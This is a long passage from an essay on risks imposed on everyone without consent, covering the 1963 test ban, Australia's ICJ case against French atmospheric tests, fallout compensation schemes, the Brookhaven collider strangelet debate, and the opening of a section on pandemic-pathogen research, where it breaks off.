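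In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both leaders were keener to reach an agreement. Sakharov urged his government to get around the inspection dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on such a treaty in Moscow in July 1963, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

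The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground, provided that no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders. More than a hundred governments signed within months, but France and China never did. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, even though Australia and New Zealand took it to the World Court, and China did so until 1980. Their atmospheric tests had a combined yield of 31 megatons.

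### Fallout or the arms race?

Public fear of fallout explains much of the treaty's form. The treaty bans the tests that spread radiation around the world but allows most others. It did little to slow weapons development, since the nuclear powers went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground. When Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans, he told them that even one lost life or one malformed baby should concern everyone, a point Pauling had been making for years.

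Fallout does less to explain why the agreement came in 1963. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961, and he refused. Protest was already widespread, but the superpowers then carried out their largest tests. By the summer of 1963 they had finished those tests, had learned to do much of their testing underground and had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. They also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries, especially China, to develop the bomb.

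von Hippel credits both the crisis and the protests, and that seems right. Years of public pressure had made atmospheric testing costly for any government that wanted to look responsible, so a ban on it was the obvious agreement to reach once the two leaders wanted one. Without the pressure, they might have chosen some other way to reduce tension. Without the crisis, the protests might have gone on for years with little result.

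### Agreement after the exposure

Most of the world's governments eventually joined the treaty, which makes it one of the clearest cases of countries jointly refusing a risk to everyone. But agreeing to stop the tests did not authorize the earlier ones. No government had asked the rest of the world before its first test, or before moving on to hydrogen bombs. By the time the three original parties stopped, they had already released 409 of the 440 megatons that atmospheric tests would eventually total.

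Even the ban was mainly the work of three governments. Other countries could sign the finished text or stay out, but they could not have ended American or Soviet testing by themselves. France and China refused to join and went on to test in the atmosphere, exposing everyone else to fallout.

People who were not yet born had even less say, although they will receive most of the dose from carbon-14. Sakharov and Pauling spoke up for them unofficially, but neither had the power to delay a test.

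People who objected to fallout had advantages that nobody outside the Manhattan Project had in 1945. They knew about the tests and could measure the radiation themselves. They could also demand an end to testing that governments meant to continue.

### Testing policy in 2026

The Partial Test Ban Treaty remains in force. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

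The major nuclear powers had gone decades without an acknowledged test explosion when President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then told officials to draw up proposals for Russian tests. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

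If either country did resume explosions, it would almost certainly conduct them underground, where the 1963 treaty allows them. A return to atmospheric testing would be a much larger step, but a government could take it without anyone else's permission, because any party may withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

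## Australia against France, and payments to people exposed to fallout

France never joined the 1963 treaty, so its Pacific neighbours could not accuse it of a breach. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, and argued that the French tests were unlawful anyway. Australia argued in part that sending fallout onto another country without its consent wrongs that country, even if nobody can show that the fallout made anyone ill.

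### What Australia asked for

*Application Instituting Proceedings* (International Court of Justice, 1973), which sets out Australia's case, lists 29 explosions that France carried out in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between July 1966 and July 1972. Most were at Mururoa atoll, some 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. The largest were two hydrogen bombs of two megatons each.

Australia told France in April 1963 that it deeply regretted the plan to test in the Pacific, and it sent formal notes of protest in 1968, 1970, 1971 and 1972. It complained that France left its protests unanswered for nine years. France replied only in February 1973, after Australia's newly elected Labor government called the tests unlawful and threatened legal action. Ministers met in Paris that April, but France would not stop testing or reveal the dates and sizes of the next explosions.

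Australia's first main claim was that all peoples have a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests "by any country". Its second was that France violated Australia's sovereignty by depositing fallout there without its consent, which took away Australia's right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. Australia also complained that France was polluting the high seas and closing parts of them to ships and aircraft.

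The first claim would make every atmospheric test unlawful. The second depends on the consent of a country's government, which could give up the objection by agreeing to the exposure. Requiring consent from governments rather than from each citizen avoids the stalemate that individual vetoes would cause, but it lets a government accept a danger that many of its citizens would refuse.

Lionel Murphy, Australia's attorney-general, told the International Court of Justice that Australia did not need to prove an injury or establish exactly how dangerous the fallout was (*Oral Arguments on the Request for the Indication of Interim Measures*, 1973). He said it was prudent to assume that no dose was safe, and that nobody should receive artificial radiation without a compensating benefit. He argued that each country should weigh the risk against the benefit for its own people. This is close to Hansson's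 view that a risk must work to the advantage of the person who bears it, except that Murphy made the exposed country's government the judge of the advantage.

### France's answers

France refused to take part in the case. It said that it had accepted the court's authority except in disputes about national defence, and that a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, which Australia also relied on, no longer gave the court jurisdiction.

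France defended its nuclear tests in a note of February 1973. It argued that foreign armies had invaded it three times in a century, that it would not give up nuclear weapons while other powers kept theirs, and that it had tested far less than those powers had. It also pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had concluded in five reports that French fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France asked which rule of international law it had broken, since Australia did not claim to have suffered any damage yet.

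The advisers' reports were awkward for Australia, although they could not settle the dispute over small doses. A French delegate to the UN went further in late 1973. He asked why governments that worried about such tiny increases did not evacuate their mountains, destroy their television sets and demolish every building over ten storeys. Murphy replied in the International Court of Justice's *Oral Arguments on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (1974) that society had accepted the radiation that comes with X-rays, aircraft and tall buildings, but that this did not entitle somebody else to add more and tell people to cut down elsewhere if they disliked it. Murphy seems right, even if the added dose is smaller than the one people accept, because accepting one risk does not mean agreeing to let someone else impose another.

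### Australia's record on its allies' tests

France first made a more uncomfortable argument in September 1963. It said Australia had not protested much larger series of tests by the United States and the Soviet Union, and had agreed in March 1962 to let the Americans use Christmas Island in the Pacific.

Australia replied three days later that it had protested about the Soviet tests, and that its prime minister had raised them with the Soviet ambassador. But its reply quoted a minister's statement that if the Americans thought it necessary for the free world's security to test in the atmosphere, they "must be free to do so".

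Britain had exploded twelve nuclear devices on Australian territory in the 1950s with the Australian government's permission. Judge Ignacio-Pinto thought this should have disqualified Australia from asking the court to stop France (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto*, 1973). He added that the bombs at Maralinga in South Australia were more powerful than the ones France was about to test. But France had already tested two bombs more than 70 times as powerful as the largest at Maralinga, which yielded about 27 kilotons.

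Australia's record does little to weaken its sovereignty claim, because a state that lets an ally use its territory does not give other states permission to do the same. Australia could also argue that American and British weapons helped to protect it and that French weapons did not.

Australia's record does more to weaken the claim that all peoples have a right to be free of atmospheric tests. Fallout from the American tests also reached countries that were not allied with the United States, and Australia could not consent for them. If people in Fiji or Peru had a right to be free of tests by any country, Australia had helped the United States violate it. Other countries could fairly ask whether Australia objected to exposure without consent or only to exposure from French tests.

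Australia's best defence was that the 1963 treaty had changed the situation. Australia had joined at once and urged every country to do the same, so it was now asking France to accept a rule that also bound Australia's own allies. A country can come to see that something it tolerated was wrong, and if past tolerance always ruled out a later objection, few governments could object to anything.

The British tests also show that a government's consent may be poor evidence that the people at risk consent. Australia's government agreed to the explosions at Maralinga, but the Aboriginal people whose land it was did not.

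### An order, more tests and a promise

On 22 June 1973 the court voted eight to six for an interim order that France avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the case was decided. The court had no means of enforcing the order, and France exploded five more devices that July and August and carried out another series between June and September 1974. Australia reported fresh fallout from both series.

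During 1974, however, French leaders began to say that they would stop testing in the atmosphere. The president's office announced in June that France would be ready to test underground after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that the series would be the last in the atmosphere, and his defence minister repeated this in October. But Murphy told the Australian Senate in September that Australia still had no legal protection if France changed its mind.

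The judges disagreed with him. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, decided on 20 December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if no other state accepts the declaration or offers anything in return. The court found that France had done so and that Australia's real aim had been to end the tests, so it ruled by nine votes to six that there was no longer a dispute to decide. It added that no question of damages arose, because Australia had not asked for any.

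Australia therefore got the result it wanted without a ruling that France had wronged anyone. France has not tested in the atmosphere since, but the lawsuit may have contributed little to that. The French government said it was moving its tests underground because its weapons programme had reached the stage where it could. New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, when France resumed underground tests in the Pacific, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

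### Can harmless fallout violate a right?

The majority avoided this question, but some judges addressed it separately. Ignacio-Pinto, who came from Dahomey (now Benin), strongly opposed nuclear testing and accepted that the fallout put Australians at considerable risk, but he still voted against the interim order. He wrote that international law contained only "a concept of responsibility after the fact". In his view, a state could do as it liked on its own territory, but owed reparation if another state clearly established that it had suffered damage. He argued that if risk alone were enough, any country could interfere in advance with its neighbours' affairs. He noted that even the 1963 treaty let its members withdraw and test again.

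This rule works fairly well for a burst dam, where victims can show that the flood harmed them. It fails for fallout because, as Sakharov pointed out, nobody can trace a death to a particular test. A government could cause thousands of deaths and never owe anything, as long as they were spread thinly enough around the world.

The Spanish judge Federico de Castro, who dissented from the 1974 judgment, took nearly the opposite view. He reasoned that if a landowner may demand that his neighbour stop sending noxious fumes across the boundary, Australia could ask France to stop depositing fallout. Four other dissenters argued in a joint opinion that Australia had wanted a ruling on the law as well as an end to the tests, and that the court should have gone on to hear its claims. The Swedish judge Sture Petrén, who voted with the majority, doubted that states had yet accepted any general rule against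 atmospheric tests.

De Castro's comparison is appealing, but neighbours usually have to put up with a little smoke, so it leaves open whether a negligible dose would count as a violation. Nearly every country also sends pollution across its borders, such as soot from power stations. If the mere arrival of unwanted particles violated sovereignty, every government could forbid its neighbours to burn coal, which is the stalemate Hansson feared.

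Australia's principle of a compensating benefit can distinguish fallout from soot. Countries send soot to one another through activities that they all carry on and mostly gain from, while Australians got nothing they wanted from French bombs. On this view, exposing people without their consent and for no benefit of their own is wrong even without proof that anyone fell ill. That seems a better account than either judge's, though countries can still dispute whether there is a benefit when the testing country insists that its weapons keep everyone safer.

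### Paying people who fell ill

Australia claimed no damages, so the case did nothing for people the tests had already harmed. The testing governments later set up or agreed to funds that mainly compensated people who had lived near the explosions or worked on the tests.

In the United States, nearly 1,200 people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site sued the government. A judge found in 1984 that the government's negligence had caused ten of the 24 cancers he considered as test cases. An appeals court overturned his decision three years later because the law protected the government from suits over policy choices of this kind.

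Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, apologizing to the people downwind and acknowledging that the government had put them at risk without their consent for the sake of national security. Claimants had to show that they had lived in a listed area for long enough during the testing years and had later developed a listed cancer. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused it. Downwind residents received $50,000, test participants received $75,000, and uranium miners received $100,000. The government had paid more than $2.6 billion on about 41,000 claims by the time the programme lapsed in June 2024.

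The original law left out the people who lived near the Trinity test in New Mexico. Congress included them when it revived the programme in July 2025, 80 years after the explosion. The new law pays downwind residents $100,000, and relatives can claim if the person has died. It covers all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho and parts of Nevada and Arizona. A claimant from New Mexico must have spent at least a year there between September 1944 and November 1962. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027. Congress left out Guam, Montana and Colorado, although campaigners there had asked to be included.

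The Marshall Islands had a more generous tribunal but far too little money to pay its awards. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it provided $150 million to settle all the islanders' claims, and the Marshall Islands set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to make awards from the fund. Anyone who had been in the islands during the testing years and had a listed illness could receive between $12,500 and $125,000, depending on the illness. The tribunal awarded about $96 million to some 2,000 people and paid roughly three-quarters of it.

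It also awarded more than $2 billion to four atolls for lost and contaminated land. Bikini's share was $563 million, of which its people received about $2.3 million, or 0.4%. They sued the United States for the rest, but American courts dismissed the suit because the islanders' government had given up their claims in a 1986 settlement. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2010. The settlement was for a fixed sum, agreed years before anyone had worked out what the claims were worth.

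France passed its own law in January 2010. It covers people who were in French Polynesia between July 1966 and the end of 1998, or near the earlier French test sites in the Sahara, and who developed one of about twenty listed diseases, nearly all of them cancers. Payments are based on a committee's assessment of each victim's losses rather than a fixed amount.

At first the law allowed the committee to reject a claim if it judged that the tests had contributed only a negligible risk. France had given Australia much the same answer in 1973. The committee rejected so many claims on this ground that it accepted only about 2% in the early years. Parliament removed the exception in 2017. A law passed in December 2018 then let the committee refuse anyone whose dose had been below one millisievert a year. In 2025 a parliamentary inquiry recommended abolishing that limit.

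### The people no scheme could identify

All three schemes dealt with the problem of proof by presuming that fallout had caused certain illnesses in certain places. This is fair where doses were high, because a substantial share of the people paid may have been made ill by fallout. The approach is unworkable when the dose is tiny and spread across the whole world.

The average fallout dose in 1963 was 0.11 millisieverts, about a ninth of the French limit. By the National Academies' figures, that dose added 5.5 to 22 cancers per million people. About one person in five, or 200,000 per million, develops cancer anyway. A scheme that paid every cancer patient in the world would therefore pay 9,000 to 36,000 people for each person that year's fallout harmed. Paying $100,000 each to a fifth of the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963 would cost $64 trillion, roughly half of the world's current annual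 economic output.

The testing governments could instead have paid only for the expected number of victims and divided the money among everyone exposed. For the 18,000 to 70,000 cancers already estimated for the 1963 dose, at the same $100,000 per case, that comes to:

18,000 × $100,000 ÷ 3,200,000,000 = about $0.56 per person

70,000 × $100,000 ÷ 3,200,000,000 = about $2.19 per person

The total of $1.8 billion to $7 billion would have been affordable, but a farmer in India who later died of leukaemia would have received at most about two dollars. Endörfer found this kind of outcome callous in the case of Jeb, who lost an arm to falling debris, though Jeb, unlike the farmer, knew what had injured him. No government has paid even that amount, and none of the three schemes sets money aside for the people who will receive most of the dose from carbon-14 after 2050.

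## The Brookhaven collider: who decides how small is small enough?

The governments that tested bombs in the atmosphere knew that everyone would receive some fallout, and they argued about how much harm it did. In 1999, by contrast, the new particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, was almost certain to harm nobody, but physicists could describe a way for it to destroy the Earth.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was at the U.S. Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Construction began in 1991 (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). The machine sent gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring at 99.995% of the speed of light. When the nuclei collided, they became hot enough to melt into quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Matter was in this state just after the Big Bang.

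Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the public alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*. In 1999 a reader named Walter Wagner worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but said it might make "strangelets", which could conceivably convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Wilczek called such a disaster implausible, but newspapers picked up the story. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. Three physicists connected with CERN, the European laboratory, published their own analysis at about the same time.

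### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of "up" and "down" quarks. Strange matter would also contain "strange" quarks, which are heavier. Nobody has observed strange matter, but it might have less energy than an ordinary nucleus, which would make it stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe what might happen if a collider made a strangelet with a negative electric charge, and if it survived long enough to come to rest:

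1. The strangelet attracts a nucleus, which has a positive charge, and absorbs it.
2. The larger strangelet captures electrons until its charge is negative again, and then attracts another nucleus.
3. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it is heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth.
4. At about five times that weight, it is larger than an atom. Its charge no longer matters, because gravity and heat keep bringing it more matter.
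5. It consumes the planet and leaves a ball about 100 metres in radius, perhaps after an explosion like a supernova.

A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and remain harmlessly in the collider wall. However, Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found that the pressure inside the Sun would overcome this repulsion, so it would be unwise to send a spacecraft containing old collider parts into the Sun.

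Physicists had good reasons to doubt that any of this could happen. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the laboratory's review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that strange matter is probably unstable in small lumps and that its charge is almost certainly positive. A collision at trillions of degrees is also unlikely to produce a fragile object, and they repeat a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. One of their models, which they considered a generous overestimate, gives one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's managers planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

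### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

That figure depends on the theory being right. The physicists also looked for evidence that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster.

Some cosmic rays are iron nuclei that cross space at nearly the speed of light. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron had struck iron there about 2 × 10²² times at energies comparable to RHIC's. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

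However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so anything it creates flies onward and may break apart before it stops. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. This left the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions, none of which had destroyed the Moon. The chance per collision was then probably no more than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶, which for RHIC's ten years gives:

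2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁶ = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000

Other assumptions give very different answers. If collisions at lower energies can also make strangelets, which the reviewers thought more likely, many more lunar collisions count and the figure falls to 2 in 100 billion. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold can make them, and only at RHIC's energy, too few such nuclei have hit the Moon to give any useful limit.

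Dar and colleagues had noticed a further gap. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a new strangelet might be almost motionless. If strangelets always formed nearly at rest relative to the colliding pair's centre of mass, those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would move at close to the speed of light, and practically none would survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until it became part of a new star, which it would destroy in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years and would have noticed many extra ones. From this, Dar and colleagues derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance of disaster over ten years of running.

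Their argument fails if strangelets last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years it takes to form a star. Such a strangelet could start growing at Brookhaven but would decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario contrived but conceded that no limit from observation alone was completely satisfactory.

Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population at the time, about 6 billion:

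| Evidence | Collisions assumed to be similar to RHIC's | Highest chance over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | Heavy nuclei, RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon | Heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
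| Moon | Heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Unknown |

### Why a bound is not an estimate

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and they are inferred from not having seen something happen. Someone who has driven a road 1,000 times without seeing a moose can be fairly confident that the chance of seeing one on any trip is below about 3 in 1,000, but the chance may be zero because the country may have no moose. Likewise, the Moon's survival is consistent with RHIC having had no chance of destroying the Earth, and Kent accepts that the risk was exactly zero if current theory is correct.

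A bound can also be less firm than it looks. Kent points out that, on the reviewers' assumptions, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk had been 1 in 100,000. Raising the confidence to 95% would mean raising the bound to about 3 in 100,000.

Álvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. He was partly right, because the result is only an upper limit on the expected deaths and may be far above the true figure. But physicists were offering the bounds as sufficient proof of safety, and a bound that allows 120 expected deaths doesn't prove safety by itself. Kent thought RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

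The physicists misinterpreted some of their own numbers. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" because their bound came to 1 in 500 million a year. But at that rate, RHIC would have had a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review gave a bound of 1 in 10,000 for iron collisions at RHIC's energy and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase and refined their calculation, lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000.

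They also said clearly that they relied mainly on theory. This was reasonable, because only a limited number of comparable events have occurred in nature, and no number of them could show that the risk is zero. Several separate pieces of theory would also have to be wrong before RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet. Kent allowed that this might be a defensible case for safety, but it was not the one the public had heard. He also warned against treating the theory and the bounds as two independent safeguards, since a mistake about strange matter could undermine both.

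### From radiation rules to 1 in 10¹⁵

To find out what risk would be acceptable, Kent looked at what regulators already allowed. British guidelines on solid radioactive waste told operators to keep reducing the danger until the people most exposed faced a risk below one in a million a year. Kent supposed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people, and then asked what chance of killing everyone would give the same number of expected deaths:

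10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6,000,000,000 = about 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The calculation assumes that a collider should meet the same standard as a waste dump, that killing a billion times as many people is at least a billion times as bad, and that the benefits of physics do not justify a looser limit. Kent thought the risk should be well below even this figure.

He then counted future lives. He assumed that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting another billion years, that the population stays at about 10 billion, that each life lasts 100 years and that nobody settles other planets. He also assumed that future lives matter as much as present ones, and that preventing them from beginning counts as a loss:

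10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

This is 10 million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10 million times stricter, or 10⁻²² a year.

The bounds for RHIC were far above these limits. The supernova bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times the looser limit, and even the lowest lunar bound is 2,000 times that limit. Theory could not easily lower the bounds enough. If there was one chance in 1,000 that the theory was badly wrong, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 10⁻¹² a year to meet the looser limit, and nobody could use the same theory to show that it was.

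The British rule sets the same limit on the risk to each of the most exposed people, however many there are. Applied literally, it would permit nearly a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, or about 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent was right to convert it into a limit on expected deaths, but the result is only a rough guide. If he had assumed that an accident would kill 300 people instead of five, his limit would have been 60 times looser. The stricter limit depends even more on guesswork. If humanity would otherwise last a million years instead of a billion, that limit becomes 10⁻¹⁹.

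### Replies to Kent

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered comparing the risk from RHIC with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than that. A more cautious version requires it to be far smaller.

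Pointing to natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, is a poor way to justify the collider's risk. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die anyway. Australia's attorney-general had given France a similar reply about everyday radiation. Kent adds that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so we should not treat even that risk as fixed.

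A better reply is that Kent's limits leave out the benefits of physics. RHIC's experiments produced important results, such as the finding that the hot matter from its collisions flows as a nearly perfect liquid, with almost no internal friction. Basic research also sometimes leads to inventions that save many lives, and the chance that RHIC would do so may have been much larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent partly accepts this argument. It is a good reason not to treat his limits as absolute, but it changes the claim from "the risk is negligible" to "the risk is worth taking", and Brookhaven had not publicly argued the second claim. Judge Richard Posner, who did weigh the costs and benefits, doubted that the research did much for anyone except physicists.

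Critics also argued that limits as strict as Kent's would stop almost every human activity. Kent answered that nobody had shown this, and that more research before the experiment could have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably. His answer is more convincing for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ than for one of 10⁻²². Jaffe and colleagues observed that no bound is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics, and someone with enough imagination could invent a way for a new kind of battery to cause a catastrophe. A strict limit works only with a rule about which dangers are plausible enough to investigate.

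*Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog about CERN's later and larger collider, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with a calculation that favours taking the risk. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes the average life X times as good. Its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing if:

(1 − 10⁻⁹) × X > 1, so X must be more than about 1.000000001

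For someone who lives 80 years, an improvement of one part in a billion is worth about two and a half seconds of life. The World Wide Web, which began at CERN, has surely given many people more than that. Counting future generations does not change the result, as long as they benefit in the same proportion.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a tiny risk of extinction need not outweigh every benefit. But it assumes a much lower risk than some of RHIC's bounds allowed. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, each person would need to gain the equivalent of seven extra hours of life to offset it. The benefits may also fade over time. If they reached only the 6 billion people then alive, while the risk threatened Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, each of those 6 billion would need more than an extra year of life, even at a risk of one in a billion.

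Readers of the post argued that the laboratory could wait, which seems to me the most serious objection. If physicists spent ten years improving the safety case and then ran the experiment, people would still get nearly all the benefits. The calculation should therefore compare the risk with the value of having the results ten years sooner, which is much smaller than their full value. The calculation also averages the benefits over everyone, so it has the weakness that Hansson found in standard risk analysis, and it does not establish who is entitled to accept the gamble.

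### Who set the limit

Nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk before Brookhaven built RHIC. The first review in effect set one when it called 1 in 10,000 comfortable. In the revised version, the reviewers said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still saw no reason to delay the collider. They had therefore judged the risk acceptable without giving a number.

The reviewers understood the physics, but they had no special authority to decide what danger the rest of the world should accept. The laboratory's director had chosen them. According to Posner, each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. One of them, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd in an interview and explained that the director could not ignore it without damaging the laboratory's reputation. None of this shows that their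 physics was wrong, and the people best able to judge a collider's safety will often be people who want to use it. But these facts are a good reason for someone else to decide how small the risk must be.

The review also came very late. Brookhaven was already commissioning the machine when the physicists finished their work in September 1999, so a recommendation to wait would have left an expensive collider idle. Physicists could have studied strangelets much earlier. In 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal, two physicists examined whether a collider might destabilize empty space. They found that cosmic rays had already produced some 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions without doing so.

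Kent understood that the U.S. government had based its authorization of the experiments partly on the original review. The revised version appeared in May 2000. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorization again or draw the public's attention to the changes, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. A new request would probably have succeeded, since the reviewers had lowered their bounds and still thought RHIC safe. But they had withdrawn the claim that the bounds alone were reassuring, and the officials who had relied on that claim should have had a chance to reconsider.

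Brookhaven made an important improvement on the Manhattan Project by publishing its review, which allowed Kent, an outsider, to find the mistakes and get some of them corrected. But he had no power to delay the experiment.

### Agencies as judges of their own experiments

Johnson argues that American law lets the agencies that run the experiments decide whether the risk is small enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy mostly regulates its own research. In the 1990s the commission's staff recommended outside regulation to remove the conflict of interest, but the proposal stalled.

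The courts offer little help. Wagner sued to stop RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000, but no judge ruled on whether the risk was acceptable. People can sue the federal government only where it has consented. The main law on injuries caused by federal employees allows compensation only after harm has occurred, and it exempts policy choices. Because of that exemption, people downwind of the Nevada test site lost their case. In another fallout case, in 1987, a federal appeals court added that judges were poorly equipped to assess officials' safety decisions.

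Johnson compares RHIC with Cassini, a spacecraft that NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997 carrying 72 pounds of plutonium. It was to swing past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed. NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere at less than one in a million and estimated that this would cause about 5,000 deaths from cancer. In NASA's analysis, mistakes in software had a probability of 3 in a trillion and mistakes in navigation 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed safely. A few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. That one failure makes those probabilities very hard to believe, though it does not prove that the Cassini estimate was wrong.

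Johnson proposes letting courts review such experiments without deferring to the agency. RHIC had no independent person with the power to say no, and a judge could at least fill that role. But an American judge would still have no mandate from the 95% of people at risk who live outside the United States.

### Agreeing on a limit in advance

Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable bounds on risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment. Experts with no stake in the experiment should then investigate, well in advance, whether it meets those bounds. He also suggested having one team argue for safety while another looks for flaws. A limit set early is harder to adjust to suit a machine that is ready to run. It would also be known beforehand, unlike Arthur Compton's supposed limit for the first atomic bomb, which he disclosed only after the war.

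Kent concedes that people may never agree on one number. Even an agreed number would not have settled the case of RHIC, because the best evidence was a theoretical argument that nobody could turn into a reliable probability. People would also have to agree on what counts as evidence and how much to allow for error in the theory.

An agreed limit would also need to cover the machine's whole life. The Brookhaven review covered about 200 billion gold collisions over ten years. RHIC ran for about 25 years, until 6 February 2026, according to CERN Courier's *Final collisions for the RHIC* (2026). Johnson found that by 2016 the laboratory had upgraded it to produce many times more collisions and had begun using copper and uranium, without a new safety assessment. If the bound per collision stays the same, ten times as many collisions raise the total bound tenfold, so the limit would have required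 a new calculation for each extension.

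## Pathogen research: a risk to everyone approved by funders

Laboratory workers sometimes catch the germs they study, and influenza has caused a pandemic about once every 30 years over the last century. A disaster at RHIC had no such precedents, so nobody could put a reliable probability on it. Pathogen research may already have started one worldwide outbreak. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) cites the view that the H1N1 flu strain that appeared in 1977 came from a laboratory accident, though other scientists think its origin is unknown.

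In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, tried to publish studies in which they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Wild H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams hoped to help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how an American advisory board asked them to hold back their papers while it considered whether the details could help someone build a weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

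The board was worried about misuse. Other scientists worried that the virus might simply escape.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger from accident records. They used American reports on biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second most secure of four levels, and multiplied the chance of an infection by the chance that it would spread widely:

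4 infections ÷ 2,044 laboratory-years = about 0.2% a year

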